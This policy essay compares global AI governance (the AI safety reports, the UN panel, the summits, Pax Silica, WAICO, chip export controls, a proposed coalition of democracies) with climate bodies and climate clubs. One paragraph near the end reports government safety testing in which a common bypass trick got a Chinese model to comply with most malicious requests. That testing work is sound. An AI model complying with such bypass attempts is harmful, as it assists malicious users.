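Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving AI. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the practice continues throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. By contrast, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap on the share of compute AI companies use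 to improve capabilities would gain about a year. These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they don't independently confirm one another.

Even if one company stopped completely, it could delay the frontier only until the next company caught up. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement.

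A worried company may also have a reason not to stop alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the example of a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops AI quickly itself, but only 60% if a rival does. By its own estimate, stopping would double the chance of a bad outcome, from 20% to 40%.

A country that cuts emissions alone has a more dependable effect than Anthropic's pause, which mostly postpones a danger that a competitor could still create. In the example of twenty countries, the country loses money but still prevents $3 billion of damage. Leakage can reduce that benefit, but otherwise each tonne avoided helps even if no one else acts.

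Acting alone can also change what others do. German solar subsidies helped make panels cheap for everyone, which probably mattered more than the emissions they saved in Germany. Amodei hopes for a similar effect from a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. If Anthropic used its six weeks to develop a safety method that its rivals adopted, the benefit could last far longer than the 2 to 3 days.

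## What have worldwide AI bodies modelled on climate bodies achieved?

A government that thinks AI is fairly safe can start a race that others would rather avoid, so a scientific account that every government trusted would be useful. Diplomats working on AI have copied the IPCC more closely than any other climate body. Its AI counterparts have published four large reports since 2024, working far faster than the IPCC. Most of the world's governments have taken part in the talks held alongside this work, but the talks have not produced a binding limit on frontier AI.

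### How the IPCC writes a report

An IPCC report begins with a meeting of experts who draft an outline for governments to approve. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the scientists who lead each working group choose from the nominees. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments both review the second. At least two review editors per chapter check that the authors have considered every comment. The panel publishes the comments with the authors' replies, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*.

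Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The authors attend to make sure any change agrees with the full report (IPCC, 2024). The delegates accept the much longer full report without debating its wording.

The IPCC's assessments take a great deal of work. The first part of the sixth, which covers the physical science, had 234 authors and editors from 64 countries, by the IPCC's own count. They were unpaid and reviewed more than 14,000 studies, according to Gulf News' *234 scientists spent years working on United Nations report for free*.

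Governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line, which makes it harder for them to dispute the findings later. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on observation of IPCC meetings from 2014 to 2022, calls this process one of the main reasons for the panel's standing among policymakers. Most government comments make the summary clearer, but delegates also remove findings that could hurt them in the climate talks. While negotiating the Paris Agreement, several governments objected to a graph of emissions by countries' income level and to a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. In another dispute, delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but relented after the authors threatened to resign.

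Even approval does not fully commit a government. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then had a statement added to the minutes that approval did not mean endorsing all the report's findings. At the climate conference later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

The assessments have also become slower. Going by the dates in Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, the first took 21 months from the opening meeting to the final report. Each later one has taken longer than the one before, and the sixth took seven years and five months, partly because of the pandemic.

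Governments still disagree about when the three main parts of the IPCC's seventh assessment should appear. Many rich countries, small island states and the poorest countries want them by 2028, in time for the next review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. They argue that countries with fewer researchers would struggle to review the drafts so quickly. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that some countries are clearly obstructing the work, but the concern about including poorer countries is partly legitimate.

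Governments failed at six meetings in a row to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment (AR7). On 4 December 2026, they agreed on a budget for 2027, just before the money was due to run out, but put off talks on the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Governments feel responsible for the IPCC's reports because they have influence over them, but that influence also lets them delay the reports.

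### Two faster panels for AI

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute runs its secretariat. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in.

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition, by 96 experts, in January 2025. It covered risks from chemical weapons to loss of control and recorded disagreements among the experts. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) notes that some thought societal-scale harm was decades away and others only a few years. Two shorter updates came out in late 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with developments in AI, and a second full edition followed in February 2026. The United States had backed the first edition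 but declined to back the second.

This report has had at least some influence on law. Experts at a Brookings discussion in July 2026 observed that its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and risks to society as a whole) appear in Chinese AI law.

The other body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Russia and China voted in favour. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They serve for three years as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Bengio also chairs this panel, with Maria Ressa,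 a journalist from the Philippines.

The panel has to write a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Members first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

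| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 1990 | 2024 (interim) | 2026 (preliminary) |
| Authors | Hundreds for each report | About 100 | 40 |
| Who chooses them | Working group leaders, mostly from government nominees | The chair, with advisers nominated by governments | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Governments approve the text | Yes, the summary line by line | No | No |
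| Time for the latest report | More than seven years | About a year | About three months |

The UN panel saved time by leaving out most of the IPCC's checks. It plans to consult outside experts more widely after the preliminary report, whereas the IPCC invites comments before it publishes. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that long review cycles help reports withstand scientific scrutiny.

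An IPCC-style cycle would hardly work for AI, though. The panel's July report put the doubling time of AI time horizons at four to seven months, and by November METR's estimate was already below that range. If a central figure can go out of date in four months, a report that took seven years would be largely out of date when it was published.

### Why the panel gives no advice

At the report's launch, one journalist asked Bengio and Ressa what commitments they would seek from governments, and another asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to test new models. They declined to propose either. Bengio said recommendations would politicise the panel's work and make it less able to supply evidence. Ressa added that a report without recommendations is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to the United Nations transcript.

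The IPCC follows the same rule and has still influenced policy. According to Carbon Brief, the IPCC's fifth assessment is credited with informing the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. But governments were already negotiating that treaty and needed a number to put in it. No comparable negotiation on AI exists, so it is less clear who would turn the AI panel's findings into rules.

Consensus also makes the panel cautious, even without governments present. Ressa described the report as the "floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different countries had to agree on it and the most contested findings needed the most evidence. This suggests that some of the IPCC's caution, which people often blame on governments, would remain if scientists wrote the summaries alone.

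### How independent is it?

The main published criticism came from researchers at Umeå University in Sweden a week after the report's release. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has not shown how it protects itself from governments or industry. The report names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money came from the technology industry, but does not give the amounts they donated or any conditions. It also contains no declarations of the panel members' interests. The panel's secretariat belongs to a UN office that promotes its own policies.

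They also object to the report's content. The panel has a mandate to document disagreement, but the report presents a broad consensus and notes only that members need not endorse every point. It warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, yet takes much of its evidence on AI capabilities from developers or people close to them. It also does not explain why it gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems.

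Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Their worry about governments rewriting the text seems the weakest, because the panel states that it had full discretion over the content. The missing declarations of interest are more serious but easy to correct. The IPCC requires its authors to disclose their interests confidentially to a standing committee, and bodies such as the European Medicines Agency publish the declarations they receive. The reliance on developers' data is harder to fix, since developers often have the only good data on their newest models.

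Before the panel was created, governments argued about how independent it should be. Developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a formal way for governments to guide the panel. Rich countries firmly opposed any such arrangement for government guidance, according to CFR. They largely won, which may have made the reports quicker and franker, but governments can more easily ignore a text they have not approved.

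### Four summits

The AI summits began as a British initiative and have moved from country to country, as the COPs do. The summits have no treaty, secretariat or fixed membership. The table leaves out the EU and other organisations.

| Summit | Countries that signed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 | Signed | Did not sign |
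| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley Park, governments agreed that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, and promised to study the risks together, which they have done through the International AI Safety Report. A smaller group of governments and companies, without China, also agreed that governments should be able to test powerful models before release. This has partly happened. The American government's testing centre made voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Brookings.

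The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. About ten had published one by the end of that summit, though xAI's was only a draft. Ministers also promised to develop proposals before Paris on what level of risk should count as severe, but governments did not agree on any common thresholds there.

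The Paris summit turned to jobs, energy use and wider access to AI. Britain refused to sign the declaration, complaining that it had too little on national security and lacked practical detail on global governance. The New Delhi declaration had the most signatories, including the United States, Britain and China, and all its measures were voluntary.

Over these four meetings, the number of countries signing roughly tripled while the promises about dangerous AI became vaguer. This resembles the Paris Agreement, which nearly every country could join because it required so little. However, the change of American government in January 2025 probably weakened the summits as much as the growth in the number of countries did. Britain and the United States did not sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, and neither has since pushed for the kind of safety promises made in Seoul.

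### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the scientific panel. It is a yearly meeting open to all 193 UN members, and companies, researchers and campaigners also take part. It does not cover military uses of AI. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers attended.

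The organisers had spent six months collecting views and received over 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions they lack. Most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building also supports safety, because a government without trained staff can neither test a model nor enforce a safety rule, but the two priorities compete for money and time on the agenda.

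The Geneva meeting ended with a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw views converging on four points: AI has great promise and wide-ranging effects, large gaps between countries persist, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. Hardly any governments would object to these points, and none of the points requires them to act.

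The meeting also produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing AI initiatives instead of creating a regulator. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), this could help countries outside the US-China rivalry agree on terms, testing methods and ways to report incidents. Costa Rica suggested reaching a minimum version by 2027. Chatham House accepts that the process cannot impose limits on the United States or China.

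The next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. It is the last one the current mandate provides for, according to participants in the Brookings discussion.

### Compared with the first COPs

The first COP, held in Berlin in 1995, decided that the commitments in the climate convention were inadequate and gave negotiators until 1997 to write stronger ones. They finished the Kyoto Protocol at the third COP, less than three years later. Three years after the Bletchley Park AI summit, governments have not begun to negotiate an AI protocol. Perlo argues that they should begin, and points out that the Berlin decision came well before scientists had reached a strong consensus on the causes of warming.

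The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI talks because the governments in Berlin already had a treaty to build on. Governments took nine years from the creation of the climate science panel in 1988 to agree on binding targets in 1997. The UN's AI panel is little more than a year old, so by that measure the AI talks are not late, though AI is changing much faster than the climate was.

Even a quickly negotiated AI protocol might not have helped much. Negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol on schedule, but the United States never ratified it, and US absence would weaken an AI protocol even more.

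### Why the United States refuses, and what others want

The American government used to support worldwide AI initiatives. In 2019 it endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in 2024 it led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. No other country at that debate opposed worldwide cooperation, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

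According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the administration refused because it thinks that global rules would slow innovation and that China has growing influence over the bodies that would write them. It would also rather have other countries adopt American technology and the standards that come with it. Kratsios also dismissed concern about existential risk as an "ideological fixation".

The refusal does not mean that the administration considers every model safe. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues describe. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump acknowledged that superintelligence has harmful elements that need careful management, but again opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*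 (2026). The administration now seems to object mainly to other countries having a say in American decisions. More evidence from a scientific panel could change a government's view of the danger but would do little to answer that objection.

China takes the opposite position in public. It wants AI rules to be made mainly at the UN and warns against leaving them to a club of wealthy nations. At Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called for coordination with the United States to keep AI under human control. CSIS interprets China's support for the UN as a way to reduce American influence and win friends among developing countries. Even if that is right, China's concern about safety may still be sincere. China also risks little by supporting the UN while the United States refuses, because nobody can yet test whether China would accept a binding limit.

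In Geneva, the EU called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU has the most extensive AI law of the three, but this summer it postponed the law's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months.

The most obvious gain for developing countries is a place in the discussion. In 2024 only seven countries, all developed, took part in every major AI governance initiative, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. About half of the members of the UN's AI panel now come from developing countries, compared with 41% of authors on the IPCC's latest physical science report, even counting those from former communist economies. Common standards would also help, because a small company in Kenya or Peru could then test its product once instead of separately for each market.

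These bodies have not raised much money. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up, asked for financing and measurable progress. The co-chairs' summary records calls for more investment, but rich countries have made no promise like the $100 billion a year in climate finance they offered at Copenhagen. Rich countries had a reason to pay then, because they needed developing countries to limit their emissions. Developing countries have little frontier AI to limit, so they have less to bargain with in AI negotiations.

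Rivalry between the United States and China may do more for other countries than the UN has. The United States seeks partners through Pax Silica, and China does so through the World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the Brookings discussion suggested that China has so far helped other countries build capacity more by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments.

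## What can a smaller coalition do about AI?

Several groups of governments are working on AI without waiting for agreement at the UN. None yet requires its members to test dangerous models before release or penalises countries that refuse. The most ambitious proposal would do both, with restricted access to advanced chips as the penalty instead of the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club.

### Codes, tests and a treaty

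The G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. Developers who follow it test their models, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Since 2025, companies have been able to describe what they do in public reports that the OECD collects, and about twenty organisations took part in the first round. The reporting rules were still being developed in May 2026, but according to Brookings, the leaders' statements from the Évian summit in June 2026 did not mention the process.

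The leaders at Évian were more concerned with who would have access to American models. A week earlier, the American order to disable two of Anthropic's models had cut off users in allied countries too. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reports that the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set international rules, and Canada agreed. The article says nobody consulted the global South, though India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt were guests at the summit. A club could reserve such access for its members, but allies who have just lost it without warning may hesitate to depend on it.

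The national AI safety institutes do more technical work. Nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, formed a network with the EU in November 2024. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests and compare their results. In 2025, for example, they tested in several languages whether AI agents would leak private data or assist with fraud and cyber-attacks. They wanted to improve the tests themselves, since small differences in how institutes set up a test can change the results for the same model. Shared rules would need this groundwork, but the network has no power to stop a model's release.

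The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they handle private companies' use of AI, and national security is exempt. The treaty therefore applies much more clearly to a welfare office that uses AI to decide claims than to a company training a frontier model.

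### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure AI's supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration at the start. The total reached 24 at a summit in June 2026, when ten signatories joined, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU. By August there were 25, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The non-binding *Pax Silica Declaration* offers trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology and supports cooperation in protecting sensitive technology, but it doesn't require anyone to test AI models or limit their capabilities.

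Ten governments signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based, are not on the list.

The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on technology security. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of a planned $250 million fund the United States has spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The most concrete project is a system for checking the origin of cargo, starting in Panama. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) describes a related scheme, Pax Pass, for partners that ship valuable AI products through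 the country.

Accounts of Pax Silica's purpose differ. In a statement carried by LatestLY, the State Department said it "is not about isolating others". *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group* (Banjo, 2026) describes a group trying to counter China's influence. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls it "an exclusive small circle". The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) emphasises secure supplies and opportunities for European business, and such benefits probably explain why many members joined.

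China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

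Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the agreement two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In November, China ratified it and its Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

WAICO concentrates on infrastructure and skills for developing countries. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what four China specialists learned around the Shanghai conference where President Xi presented the organisation. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years to people from developing countries, apparently including countries outside WAICO. About 1,000 places a year is a modest benefit for a group of 38 countries. WAICO's agreement also says that AI should be safe, but there is no sign so far that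 members must restrict anything.

### What middle powers could do

A third option is for countries with advanced economies but no leading AI company to work together. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, urged middle powers to do this in a speech at Davos in January 2026, so that none of them would have to bargain alone with a great power. One proposal, often called an "Airbus for AI", is for them to pool money and computing power to build their own frontier models. This would be difficult because they would have to keep up with the spending of the largest American technology companies.

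Middle powers might have more influence through the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea make chipmaking machines, chips and memory that American AI companies cannot replace. They could refuse to supply any country that does not test frontier models, including the United States and China. But they rely on American military protection, and their factories use American technology. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining position.

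Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, thinks that governments outside the two great powers are already building something useful. Turbov's project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union, NATO and the G20, and found that these bodies want similar things, such as AI decisions that people can examine and contest, but pursue them in different ways. Countries could therefore accept each other's rules as equivalent without making them identical. This could work well for AI in hospitals or public services. But the shared priorities don't settle when a company must stop training a model, which is much harder to agree on than the principle that AI should be accountable.

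### A coalition of democracies, and the case against it

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a stronger coalition, starting with rules at home. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block a model that failed. Democracies would then coordinate these rules so that companies would face compatible standards in different countries and regulators could learn from each other.

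The coalition would also share chips and chip-making equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would defend each other against hostile uses of AI, spread its economic benefits and reject its use for mass repression. Amodei expects democracies to join first and other countries to follow as membership becomes more valuable and exclusion more damaging, until, ideally, the whole world belongs.

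The argument for denying chips to rivals rests on how much power AI might give a country. Amodei compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If that is right, selling a rival the chips it needs to catch up would be reckless. Amodei's company benefits from restrictions on Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check the evidence but doesn't make the argument wrong.

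In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models but objects to a closed coalition. A pathogen designed with AI would spread to members and outsiders alike. To prevent such disasters, inspectors need access to the places where the dangers arise, which will not all be in friendly countries. People are also more likely to follow rules they helped write. Developing countries, many of which have weak hospitals and poorly protected computer systems, appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits.

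Ryan's preferred model for AI governance is the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which were designed for rivals as well as friends. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major leap in AI capability, with the most exposed countries helping to set the standards. A body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Ryan acknowledges that verification is hard and that talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, but sees these difficulties as a reason to start early.

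A coalition that included the United States and most other rich democracies could oversee around 80% of the known large-scale compute. However, about a third of the notable models released in 2025 came from China, so the coalition could not directly see how developers made them. Ryan is right that this is a serious gap. But testing the other two-thirds would reduce the danger, and democracies could start without anyone else's permission.

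Ryan's alternative would take longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect thirteen years later. A General Assembly process would also need the cooperation of an American government that rejects global control of AI. The nuclear precedent also includes a smaller group, a few exporters of nuclear technology that agreed in the 1970s on conditions for selling it. They restricted supplies as Amodei proposes, but the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, helped to set the conditions.

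The testing half of Amodei's plan is therefore a good start, even if it falls short of what Ryan wants. The other half, denying chips to adversaries, is harder to justify on safety grounds alone. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months over China would ease the pressure to release models before they are safe. But American companies would still fear losing customers to each other. The lead would give them time for safety only if a common rule made all of them use it for that purpose.

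The United States has no such rule. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order is voluntary and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Brookings. The United States already denies advanced chips to China, so the coalition's main member has adopted the plan's chip restrictions but not the part that would restrain its own companies.

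### Chips instead of tariffs

Nvidia, TSMC and ASML largely control the supply of advanced AI chips. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean and American firms supply most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. A few governments can therefore keep the best chips from a country, whereas a climate club needs members with a large share of world trade for its tariff to hurt non-members.

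The United States has used this position against China in stages. The first Trump administration persuaded the Netherlands not to sell China the ultraviolet machines. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and a much wider range of chip-making equipment.

These controls have hurt China. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies probably made around a hundred times as many of them. Anthropic cites an analysis suggesting that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

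Chhabra works for Anthropic, so both sets of figures come from a company that campaigns for the controls. Graylin and colleagues are more sceptical of the controls but also found that they constrain China. People in the Chinese industry described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind, and developers lose time adapting their models to the chips. Graylin and colleagues' contacts thought China was about five years from having its own usable ultraviolet machines.

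One weakness of withholding chips to enforce a club, though, is that a country that bans exports gives up sales, whereas a tariff brings in money for the country that imposes it. Exporters have a strong temptation to sell, since China spent over $400 billion on imported semiconductors of all kinds in 2024, more than it spent on imported oil.

Chhabra urged senators on 2 December 2025 to keep Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best, out of China. Six days later, President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. That would be closer to an export tax than a ban, because it would raise money, as a tariff does, while letting China get the chips. Other members of a chip club would have reason to doubt that the United States would keep its own rules when a sale looked profitable.

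### How chips and models reach outsiders

Smuggling is the simplest way around the controls. Anthropic reports that US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips. The Panama project is supposed to improve the tracking of shipments, which could help catch such schemes.

Tracking chips doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, because the chips never enter China. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. US export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use from another country. Graylin and colleagues also heard that Chinese companies train frontier models largely on recent Nvidia hardware accessed through partners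 abroad. This may be a bigger gap than smuggling, but it would be easier to close, since data centre owners could lose their chip supply if they rented to forbidden customers.

China can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei showed a system that links 8,192 chips to work as one large computer. Graylin and colleagues judge this expensive but workable for training models. It does much less to reduce the cost of answering users' questions afterwards. Supporters of the controls see such costs as the intended effect, while critics worry that China will keep its workarounds permanently, even if the United States changes its policy.

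Models spread more easily than chips. Developers can train one model on the answers of another, a method called *distillation*. Anthropic says that Chinese companies use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models for this purpose. Open-weight models also reach countries that a coalition wants to exclude.

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

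A few months can still matter when progress is fast. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, a model three months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and a model six to seven months behind can handle tasks about a third to a quarter as long. This is only a rough guide, because METR's tasks don't measure the ability to carry out cyber-attacks. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

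It is hard to know whether the short lag means the controls have failed, because without them Chinese models might be level with American ones or ahead. Graylin judges that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly", which seems fair. The controls make AI development slower and more expensive in China, but they haven't kept its companies far behind the frontier.

The length of the lag also limits what a club can demand in return for access. Suppose a country values the best closed models at 100 and the best free ones at 85. The club can ask it to accept rules whose burden it puts at up to 15. If the free models were 18 months behind and worth only 40, that limit would rise to 60. Controlling access to chips gives the club some extra leverage, because a government that downloads a model still needs hardware to run it for millions of people. This leverage works better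 on governments than on criminals, because a small group planning an attack may need very little hardware.

Denying access to closed models could make some risks worse by sending users to models with weaker safeguards, a form of leakage. The US government's testing centre found that a 2025 version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anthropic cites an April 2026 assessment in which a newer Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, also refused far fewer requests related to weapons of mass destruction than American models did.

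### A club to join, or a barrier

A climate club puts a tariff on a country until it adopts the agreed carbon price. China has no similar way to get the current US chip controls lifted. Testing its models, publishing safety plans or admitting inspectors would not restore its access to chips, because the United States has not made any of these a condition. The controls may slow a military rival, but without such a condition they cannot reward China for safer behaviour.

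The table compares how open each arrangement is, based on its formal conditions. It does not cover the political pressure a government may face to join or stay out.

| Arrangement | Who can join | What a member must do | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process | G7 members, with a wider group of supporters | Nothing binding | Very little |
| Network of AI institutes | Governments the members accept | Nothing binding | A part in joint tests |
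| Council of Europe treaty | States in Europe and others by invitation | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI | Very little |
| Pax Silica | Governments that the United States and its partners trust | Nothing binding | Possibly investment and easier access to chips |
| WAICO | Any country, according to China | Accept the founding agreement | Possibly help with skills and infrastructure |
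| Amodei's coalition (proposed) | Democracies first, then others that meet its standards | Test models, deny chips to adversaries, reject repression | Advanced chips and equipment |

Amodei's coalition would be open to China in principle but probably not in practice. To join, a country would have to reject AI-powered repression, and Anthropic's own paper describes the Chinese government's use of AI to censor speech and persecute ethnic minorities. The Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to give up such tools to obtain chips. The coalition could still insist on this condition for moral reasons, but it could not then offer China chips in exchange for safety measures alone.

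One solution is to set separate conditions for separate benefits. Members could reserve military cooperation for democracies but offer some chips, or access to particular data centres, to any country that lets inspectors check how it tests frontier models. This would resemble Barrett's advice to divide a climate problem into linked agreements. But the same chips could strengthen China's army, so a coalition might offer only rented computing power that it could monitor and withdraw. China would then have to trust the coalition not to withdraw it for unrelated reasons, but Graylin and colleagues heard repeated doubts that the United States would honour an agreement.

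Access to chips can also depend on conditions unrelated to AI safety. According to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the United Arab Emirates "following support in Iran conflict". Washington may have good reasons for such a bargain, but if countries can get chips by helping in a war, they have less reason to accept burdensome safety rules, and other governments will see the restrictions as a general tool of American foreign policy.

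### When there are two clubs

Nordhaus's model allowed for only one club, but AI may have two. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed WAICO's founding agreement three weeks later, so a country can currently belong to both. This helps smaller countries, which can seek chips and investment from one side and training and cheap models from the other, and it gives each side a reason to improve its offer.

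Competition is less helpful for safety. In the earlier example, a country would accept rules costing up to 15 to get models worth 100 instead of 85. If a rival club offered it a package worth 95 without conditions, the first club could ask for rules costing at most 5. Each club would be tempted to drop any requirement that put off new members. At present neither imposes a significant safety requirement, so the main danger is that neither ever will.

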